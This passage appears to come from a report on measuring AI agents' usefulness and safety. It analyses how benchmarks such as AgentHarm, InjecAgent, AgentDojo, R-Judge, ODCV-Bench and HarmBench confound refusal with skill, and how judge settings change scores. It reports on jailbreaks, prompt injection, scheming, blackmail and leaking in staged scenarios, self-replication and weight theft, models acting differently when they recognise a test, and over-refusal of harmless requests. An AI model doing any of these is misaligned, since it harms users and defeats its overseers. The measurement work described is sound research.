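GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the professional. With a win rate of 39%, however, the expected time including checking and rework is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so using the model makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Even a win rate of 95% would raise that to only about three times. Bigger savings would require quicker checks or a model reliable enough to use without them.

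Skipping the checks is risky if rare failures are expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's. The experts called about 3% of these catastrophic, which included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 1.8% of all its results were catastrophic. Someone who used 50 results without checking them would have about a 60% chance of at least one catastrophe, assuming independent errors. The average task took $361 worth of a professional's time, so the savings would disappear if a catastrophe cost more than about $20,000 on average.

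### Usable work that counts as a loss

The same ratings show how a benchmark can understate a model's ability. GDPval's win rate counts a result slightly worse than an expert's the same as a useless one. But the second group of experts considered only about 29% of GPT-5's losing results bad or catastrophic. They rated most of the others acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and some better.

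If 71% of GPT-5's losing results were usable, those usable losses made up about 43% of all its results. Adding the 39% that won brings the usable share to about 82%. A company that wants a first draft for an employee to improve would care more about the 82%, while one that wants to replace an expert's finished work would care more about the 39%.

### The case for ordinary benchmarks

Tests of real work are slow and expensive to run, whereas a program can grade GPQA Diamond in seconds. For GDPval, experts made nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks for every model. Each comparison took over an hour, so evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The Remote Labor Index needs about 137 hours of evaluators' time per model, and the budget for Fable 5 allowed up to $36,000 for the projects themselves.

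The results also depend on human judgement, which varies. Pairs of GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the repairs that their own projects had merged. These studies also have only 95 to 240 tasks, too few to separate closely matched models.

Ordinary benchmarks are cheaper and track general progress. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and the models that raised them in 2026 also completed far more freelance projects than their predecessors. METR says its findings are not a reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. Even the Center for AI Safety's automated judge, which more than doubled the scores of the newest models, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did (rank correlation 0.90). A company could reasonably use benchmarks to choose two or three candidates, then try them on a sample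 of its own bug reports and have its programmers review the patches as usual.

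## What a poor safety score means under different test designs

A company choosing between two or three models may also want to know which is the safest, but many safety scores mix what a model can do with what it is willing to do. A model may complete few harmful tasks because it refuses them, or because it isn't good enough to finish them.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 safety benchmarks for agents published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, not whether the model can still do useful work. A model that refused every request would look safe on most of them.

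### Seven kinds of safety test

The table sorts safety tests by what the model has to do. "Poor" means worrying, which for a dangerous-capability test is a high score.

| Test, with examples | Poor result | Plain reading | What else could produce it | Measurement that separates the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability (RepliBench, ExploitGym) | High score | The model has the skill | Leaked answers, a lax grader | Logs, newly written items |
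| Refusal of harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Few refusals | The model helps with harm | Requests that aren't harmful, useless answers, a strict judge | Human checks of the requests, a rating of the help given |
| Resistance to attacks (InjecAgent, AgentDojo, WASP) | High attack success rate | The model gives in to attackers | More attempts, discarded outputs, more skill at finishing the attacker's task | Equal attempts, partial and full successes, share of valid outputs |
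| Over-refusal (XSTest, OR-Bench) | Many refusals | The model is too cautious | Prompts that are in fact harmful, or chosen because models refuse them | Refusal rates on harmful and everyday requests |
| Harmful multi-step tasks (AgentHarm) | High completion score | The model is willing to do harm | More skill, with the same willingness | Refusal rate, score on harmless versions of the tasks |
| Spotting danger in a record (R-Judge) | Low score | The model can't recognise danger | A reluctance to raise alarms, a metric that rewards constant alarms | Separate error rates on dangerous and harmless records |
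| Conduct in staged dilemmas (ODCV-Bench) | Frequent misconduct | The model tends to misbehave | Obedience to orders, details of the scenario | Versions without the order or the temptation |

RepliBench tests whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, which includes stealing its own weights and obtaining computing power. A high score is good evidence of this ability once evaluators have used the logs to rule out leaked answers. A low score is more ambiguous, because a model that refuses gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill. Refusals can lower scores substantially, as they did for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing a version of the model without refusal training.

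### Refusal and skill in AgentHarm

The mixture of willingness and skill is easiest to see in a benchmark of harmful tasks that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, built from 110 malicious requests in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. The agent works with harmless imitations of real tools. In one task, a user wants it to order a forged passport on the dark web. The grader checks whether the agent used the right tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address and actually asked for the passport. Each check earns part of the credit. Turned round so that higher is safer, the score is

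safety = 1 − mean share of grading criteria met

Suppose that a model refuses a share r of the tasks and earns nothing on them, and that it meets an average share c of the criteria on the rest. Then

safety = 1 − (1 − r)c

Four imaginary models show what the formula hides.

| Model | Tasks refused | Criteria met on the rest | Safety | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 100% |
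| B | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| D | 100% | – | 1.0 | 100% |

Model A refuses half of the tasks and completes the rest perfectly, while Model B refuses none and gets halfway through each. Model C attempts every harmful request and always fails, but it gets the same safety score as Model D, which refuses every task.

The difference matters when the models change. If B and C became fully competent without being taught to refuse, their scores would fall to 0. A and D would keep their scores if they became more competent, but a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) could reduce those to 0 too.

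AgentHarm's other measurements distinguish the four models. AgentHarm uses a judge to count refusals and also reports the score on the tasks that the model didn't refuse. It pairs each harmful task with a harmless twin on the same topic, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport for the passport task. The twins are needed because the tasks a model agrees to do may be easier or harder than those it refuses, and because a model like D has no attempted tasks to score.

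Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2024 results include real cases of both problems. The safety scores here come from applying the formula to their harm scores.

| Model | Safety | Tasks refused | Criteria met on the rest | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.378 | 0.8% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.375 | 22.0% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.865 | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
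| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.926 | 75.5% | 29.3% | 39.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini look equally safe, but GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost nothing. With GPT-4o mini's success rate on the tasks it attempted, its safety score would have been about 0.23. Gemini 1.0 Pro looks safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though it refused fewer tasks. With Sonnet's success rate, it would have scored about 0.78 and ranked below Sonnet. (A technical error also made the researchers skip about 16% of the tasks for Gemini models.)

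A jailbreak affected these models unequally for the same reason. It cut GPT-4o's refusals from 48.9% to 13.6% and raised its harm score from 48.4% to 72.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm score barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.0%, because the model refused so few requests without the jailbreak. Judged only by the change under attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have seemed more robust.

Counting refusals doesn't perfectly separate willingness from skill. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task and then did something better without saying so, such as writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the user wanted one that encouraged it. That lowers its completion score without counting as a refusal. Other models refuse only after several steps, when they have already received some credit for harm.

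Refusal rates in ordinary chat are also a poor guide to what an agent will do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote agent tasks as similar requests that needed no tools, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 50.0% to 72.7%. They suggest that developers had focused refusal training on chat.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing everything, so testers also need to know how often it refuses harmless ones. *XSTest* (2023) measures this with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. It attributes many false refusals to models reacting to particular words rather than the meaning of the request.

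XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, and by 2024 some leading models answered nearly all of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts to get 80,000. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as several harmless ones, then three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark also has a hard set of about 1,000 prompts and a separate set of 600 harmful ones.

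Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Much of the difference between the models was therefore in how readily they refused, not how well they distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer could raise its model's rank on a test based on harmful prompts by making the model refuse more of everything. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and Cui and colleagues already found newer ones refusing fewer harmless prompts.

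A high refusal rate on the hard set is weak evidence of how often users would meet the problem, because the set contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Some of the refusals may also be right. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could still be harmful. Selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to concentrate the harmful ones in the hard set, unless a later check removed them.

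Over-refusal also shows why tendencies need a different scale from skills. More skill is nearly always better on a capability test, but a model can be too cautious or too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a mathematical model for measuring tendencies and reports that they lead to predictable differences in performance between AI systems with similar capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more tendencies. Each test item has a labelled interval on a scale from −3 to +3, and testers use instructions to move the model up and down that scale before estimating its position.

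### Resistance to attacks

Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text the agent will read. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that browse the web. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which *WASP* calls "security by incompetence". A tester who counted only finished attacks would report good security, and that result would get worse as the agents became more capable, even if they became no easier to fool.

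The number of attempts can change an attack success rate even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another on the same model. The study took the best of 392 responses to each request for the first method, but only one response for the second. The two figures aren't comparable because, as with pass@k, extra attempts alone raise the rate. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a list of plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each without a jailbreak. At a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, though some of them weren't really harmful. A rate over many attempts is appropriate when an attacker can keep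 retrying, and a rate for one attempt is appropriate when the provider would block the attacker after the first failure.

### Conduct in staged dilemmas

Some tests put a model in a fictional job and give it a reason to break the rules. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical or legal limit. One version of each scenario explicitly instructs the agent to achieve the outcome, and another only gives it an incentive to do so. Misconduct in the instructed version could be obedience, but in the incentive version the agent has to come up with the misconduct itself. Li and colleagues note that some models behaved worse in the incentive version.

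Rates from such tests depend heavily on how the test is set up. Li and colleagues describe a study of scheming, in which agents secretly pursue goals their users don't share. Removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. The model may have been just as inclined to scheme without the tool but had less opportunity. A low rate therefore doesn't show good character in general, and a high rate may not carry over to a job without the tool. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

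Even a technical fault can look like good behavior. When one team tested MiniMax-M3 on scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak secrets, many of its answers were cut off before it could do either. The team excluded the model from that comparison because a truncated answer isn't evidence of restraint.

### One set of models, three rankings

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed check so far of whether one agent-safety score can substitute for another. It reported results in July 2026 for up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code. AgentHarm measures help with harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure resistance to prompt injection. R-Judge tests whether a model can judge from a record of an agent's actions whether the agent behaved unsafely. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too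 few for a useful comparison, but 18 completed the other three.

These five models illustrate the disagreement. Each cell has the score, with higher meaning safer, and the rank among the 18.

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records passed | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 (15th) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.81 (2nd) |
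| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

A buyer who used AgentHarm alone would choose Llama 3.1 8B, which is last or second to last on the other two tests. Each benchmark's ranking stayed nearly the same when the researchers resampled its items, so the choice of items doesn't explain the disagreement. The three rankings could all be right, because the tests measure different behaviour.

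Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.02 between how many harmless records a model passed on R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. The correlation for their first seven models was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but seven models with unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time. The 18-model figure is also uncertain. It ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models were left out at a time, so the audit doesn't establish that the two scores are unrelated.

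Li and colleagues had already compared 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. They measured agreement between the four rankings on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.10. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because ten of the 12 models never fell for an attack on InjecAgent, so that test barely ranked them.

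GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues explain the 100% by saying that capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones, but then the same agents should have followed some of the planted instructions in InjecAgent. An accidentally reversed AgentDojo scale would produce the same pattern. If that happened, the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench would be +0.53 instead of −0.53, and the two tests would broadly agree.

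### When always answering "unsafe" beats a real judgement

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that really are unsafe. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of all the records that are unsafe. Therefore

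F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe (p = 0.527), so the program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Of the 21 models with usable answers, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues say that all five can tell unsafe records from safe ones to some degree. That is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on unsafe and safe records) was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for coin tosses.

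F1 can also give nearly the same score to models with opposite faults. OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.702, passed 97% of the harmless records but missed about 45% of the unsafe ones, judging by its balanced accuracy of 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B, whose F1 works out to about 0.70, caught practically all of the unsafe records but passed only 4% of the harmless ones, so as a monitor it would raise an alarm almost all the time.

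F1 favors a program that always answers "unsafe", but balanced accuracy removes that advantage by giving the program 0.5. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels safe, has the opposite weakness to F1, because a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score. Reporting the success rates on unsafe and harmless records separately is the simplest solution, as it is for refusals.

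A low R-Judge score can also reflect limited general knowledge. *R-Judge* (2024) acknowledges that the task demands knowledge and reasoning. In the audit, balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA Diamond, while specificity had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.07. R-Judge therefore looks more like a test of general capability when scored by balanced accuracy than when scored by specificity.

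### Outputs that the grader can't use

Some attacks in *InjecAgent* (2024) are meant to make the agent take a harmful action immediately, and they succeed if the agent's next step is to use the attacker's tool. Others are meant to steal data, and they succeed only if the agent collects the data and sends it. The benchmark calculates its attack success rate only from valid outputs, which are those the grader can read as actions.

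Weak models can give invalid outputs on most of a test. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid outputs for 116 of the audit's 300 items and resisted the attack in 37 of those, or 31.9%. Counting the 184 invalid outputs as safe would raise its resistance rate to 73.7% (221 of 300), while counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12.3% (37 of 300).

| Model | Valid outputs | Attacks resisted, valid outputs only | If invalid outputs count as successful attacks | If they count as safe |
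|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 248 of 300 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.1 nano beats o3-mini under the official rule, but o3-mini would win if invalid outputs counted as successful attacks. Counting them that way is harsh because a garbled output usually does no harm, but counting them as safe rewards a model for being unable to use its tools, as AgentHarm's score does. More capable models also tended to give more valid outputs (rank correlation 0.55), so the missing results are not a random sample. A tester could retry the invalid items or fix the format, and should at least publish the share of valid outputs next to the score.

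### What remains after adjusting for capability

Wang and colleagues also examined whether the three safety scores predict anything beyond general knowledge. They measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA Diamond. They compared the safety scores with three outside results: success on simulated customer service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and safe responses to harmful requests from StrongREJECT under three jailbreaks. To adjust for capability, they used each model's capability rank to predict its rank on the safety score and on the outside result, then correlated the errors in the two predictions.

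| | Customer service success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only AgentHarm's correlation with safety under jailbreaks was statistically significant after the adjustment. The correlation's 95% interval, which accounts for similarities between models from the same developer, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm measures that behaviour, but not that it measures safety in general.

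Wang and colleagues found no correlation between safety on AgentHarm and refusing harmless prompts from XSTest (−0.01 across 17 models), so AgentHarm does not seem to simply reward models that refuse everything. Claude 3 Haiku may be an exception. It refused 60% of the harmless prompts, twice as many as the next most cautious model, so general caution probably contributed to its second place on AgentHarm.

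The other adjusted results are inconclusive. With about 18 models, the audit could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it may have missed moderate ones. The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks is also uncertain. It shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the comparison grew from 21 to 40 models, and both figures are compatible with no relationship. Models with similar capability scores behaved very differently in these scenarios. Of three models near the top for capability, o3-mini blackmailed someone or leaked secrets in 1% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V3 in 81%. Mistral Large did so in 85%.

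The adjustment covers only the kind of knowledge found in multiple-choice tests, not planning or tool use, which probably matter more for an agent's success at harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe the whole analysis as exploratory. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had been very safe on it, the interval for AgentHarm's correlation with safety under jailbreaks would include zero. None of the 18 models in the three-way comparison is a current frontier model, so the rankings are of little use to a buyer in December 2026. The F1 result doesn't depend on the models, since it follows from the formula and the share of unsafe records.

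## How the choice of prompts and judge changes a safety score

Benchmarks that test different behaviours can rank models differently and all be correct. But results also differ between benchmarks that measure the same behaviour, such as whether a model helps with harmful requests. Much of that difference comes from how each benchmark classifies replies as unsafe.

### Why harmfulness needs a judgement

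There is no answer key for harm, as there is for arithmetic. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. If one model refuses and another gives step-by-step instructions, almost everyone will agree that the second reply is harmful. But a third model might explain in general terms how people crack weak passwords, warn that this is illegal and give no steps. A grader who objects to any explanation will mark that reply unsafe, but one who objects only to usable instructions will not.

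For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 replies from open models. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 93% of the replies, but mainly because most were plainly harmless. Both marked only 93 of the 171 replies that at least one of them marked as harmful.

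Most benchmarks use a judge model to decide whether a reply is unsafe. The result depends on the model, its instructions, its scoring scale and the threshold at which a reply counts as unsafe. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tests for deception and similar behaviour, and flags a response if it meets a large enough share of the criteria in a rubric. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the flagged rate for GLM-5, an open Chinese model, from 48.2% to 2.9%. The ranking of the 11 models hardly changed, so the threshold mattered far more for estimating how often a model misbehaves than for choosing between models.

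### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring. They chose five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies. Each benchmark supplied a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. They graded every prompt set with every scorer, giving 25 combinations.

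Four of the 13 open models were standard, three had been modified to stop refusing, and six had been trained further, some of them for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same replies, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from chance variation in the models' answers.

The table shows what happened to the replies to one benchmark's prompts, ForbiddenQuestions.

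| Scorer | Judge model | What makes a reply unsafe | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It gives some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | It scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for helping to break the policy | about 29% |
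| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

A news report could truthfully say that these models gave unsafe answers 97% of the time or 12% of the time. Khan and Hadfield-Menell didn't test the judge model separately from its instructions, but three of the scorers use the same judge model and still differ by 16 points. That difference must come from the instructions, scale and threshold. (StrongREJECT scores replies from 0 to 1 and the paper gives no threshold for it, so the 45% may be an average score instead of a share of replies.)

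Two benchmarks with similar average scores aren't necessarily interchangeable. With their own prompts, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench gave almost the same average, 0.21 and 0.20. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, StrongREJECT's average was nearly four times JailbreakBench's.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly everything on the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when they changed only the scorer and 0.099 when they changed only the prompts. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer doesn't seem to have caused this difference, because including its near-constant 97% unsafe rate would have made the variation between scorers much larger.

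The evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is weak. Changing the scorer had a larger effect than changing the prompts for only 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The gap was narrower for the four standard models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nobody has repeated the experiment on frontier models, whose replies may be easier or harder to judge.

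The choice of prompts affected how much the scorers disagreed. They disagreed most about replies to HarmEval's prompts, which its creators had selected with a program that detects toxic language. A prompt can be toxic in tone without making clear what a harmful answer would contain. The scorers disagreed least about replies to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose creators had looked for requests with specific answers.

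### Which models change places

Models at either end of the ranking mostly stayed there. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more depending on the prompts and scorer. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions, and a medical model and another finance model each moved across six.

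A single benchmark can therefore identify a model that refuses almost nothing. It is less useful to a buyer comparing models that all refuse most harmful requests, because their scores are likely to be close.

### Whether benchmarks agree about a kind of harm

A buyer may care about one kind of harm, such as fraud or breaches of privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether category scores mean the same thing on different benchmarks. They used the multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959.

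Suppose teachers and parents both rate a group of children for honesty and diligence. If the honesty ratings measure honesty, the teachers' honesty ratings should match the parents', and more closely than they match the teachers' own diligence ratings. If they don't, the ratings may depend more on who gave them than on the children's honesty. In the safety study, the harm categories correspond to honesty and diligence, and the benchmarks to teachers and parents.

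| Harm category | Rank correlation with the same category on other benchmarks | Rank correlation with other categories on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
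| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The top four categories pass the test, but with 13 models their margins of 0.003 to 0.029 are too small to be meaningful. The large difference is that benchmarks rank the models in much the same order in the first six categories but not in the last three. The mix of models probably raised many of these correlations, since a model modified to stop refusing will look unsafe in almost any category. That makes the low agreement on privacy more surprising.

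Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Some asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. One scorer would flag any substantial explanation, while another would flag only usable steps. The privacy prompts also differ between benchmarks, because the study matched categories by their labels. Anyone who claims that one model protects privacy better than another therefore needs to name the benchmark used.

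### The wording of the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' replies to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, using twelve versions of the instructions that all defined harm the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Rewording the instructions could by itself change that share by 20 percentage points.

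Most of this sensitivity came from requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The harmful rate on those requests varied by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. The full range of the overall rate averaged 13.4 points across the six models. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points.

The wording rarely changed which model looked safer. DeepSeek V3 came last under all twelve versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under nine, less safe under two and equally safe under one, and it never trailed by more than 1.8 points. However, Sonnet was judging its own replies, and Zhang had no human labels to check which version was most accurate.

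Detailed criteria can make the choice of judge matter much less. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on risks for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, gives its judge a reference answer and fixed criteria. Replacing GPT-5 as the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed five models' scores by at most 1.5 points each. On one part of the test, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.1% with GPT-5 as the judge, 54.9% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.5% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. This approach is harder to use when a request has many acceptable responses.

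### One trait or several in HarmBench

Copyright also stands out in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit by Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026). They used results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, to test whether a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain models' scores. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure that trait, but three were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study.

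The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. Two judges had scored each reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave full marks. If one trait explains the results, the chance that a model passes an item should follow

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope. Once θ is known, it shouldn't help to know that the model did unusually well on a particular type of item.

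Stewart and colleagues compared this with a version that gives each model three values of θ, one for direct requests, one for requests set in a longer context and one for copyrighted text. They fitted both versions to 80% of the results, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits. They measured the errors by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the formula gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and predicting a probability of 50% every time scores 0.693.

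The best one-trait formula, which also allowed each item a minimum pass rate, had a log-loss of 0.322. The three-trait formula had a log-loss of 0.258 and predicted better on all five splits. The typical probability given to the correct outcome rose from 72% with one trait to 77% with three. Using seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's subject categories, lowered the log-loss only slightly more, to 0.255. The audit shows that one trait is too few but doesn't establish the right number.

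Copyright was the least closely related to the other types. The tendencies for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. A model can't recite a book it hasn't memorised, so it may pass a copyright item without any inclination to refuse. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one (log-loss of 0.278 versus 0.293). This is weaker evidence, partly because the one-trait formula in that comparison had performed poorly on the full set.

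Two models with the same HarmBench total can therefore differ greatly in which items they fail. Suppose one model passes 20% of the 100 copyright items and 95% of the 298 other items, while another passes 95% of the copyright items and 70% of the others. Both score 76%, but the second model fails six times as many of the non-copyright items.

The audit found a similar effect when it compared developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall tendencies to refuse still differed in their pass rates on 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately on each of the three types, pass rates differed on only one item. The groups were small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and a looser pass mark might have given different results.

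### How a judge's errors change the score

Comparing judges with one another doesn't show which is right. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared its judge's verdicts on 500 replies with labels from people who hadn't seen those verdicts.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of replies. It wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe replies (13.7%) but missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%), so it reported 226 unsafe replies where people found 186.

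These error rates would matter more for a safer model, because nearly all of its replies would be candidates for false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

reported rate = d × t + f × (1 − t)

If a judge catches 98.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 13.7% of safe ones, a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would get a reported rate of 14.5%. A model with a true rate of 5% would get 17.9%. The second model gives unsafe replies five times as often, but its reported rate is only 3.4 percentage points higher.

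Solving the formula for t corrects the error:

t = (reported rate − f)/(d − f)

This correction works only if d and f are right for the model being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models. If the judge wrongly flags only 10% of the safe replies from the model with a true rate of 5%, that model's reported rate is 14.4%. Correcting with f = 0.137 would then give an estimated true rate of 0.9%, making the model look safer than the one with a true rate of 1%.

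Such differences are plausible because judges are especially unreliable on replies that help in a limited way. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a judge agreed with a human rater on 35 of 38 replies that the rater classed as compliance and 18 of 21 classed as refusals, but on only 5 of 27 classed as safe help. A judge could therefore misclassify more replies from a model that often offers a safe alternative than from one that simply refuses.

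Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. Three of the judges tested for *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Using several judges may not help if they share the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on replies to jailbreaks and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance. They were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. But people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most clear refusals, so the result applies to difficult cases.

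### Comparing two models fairly

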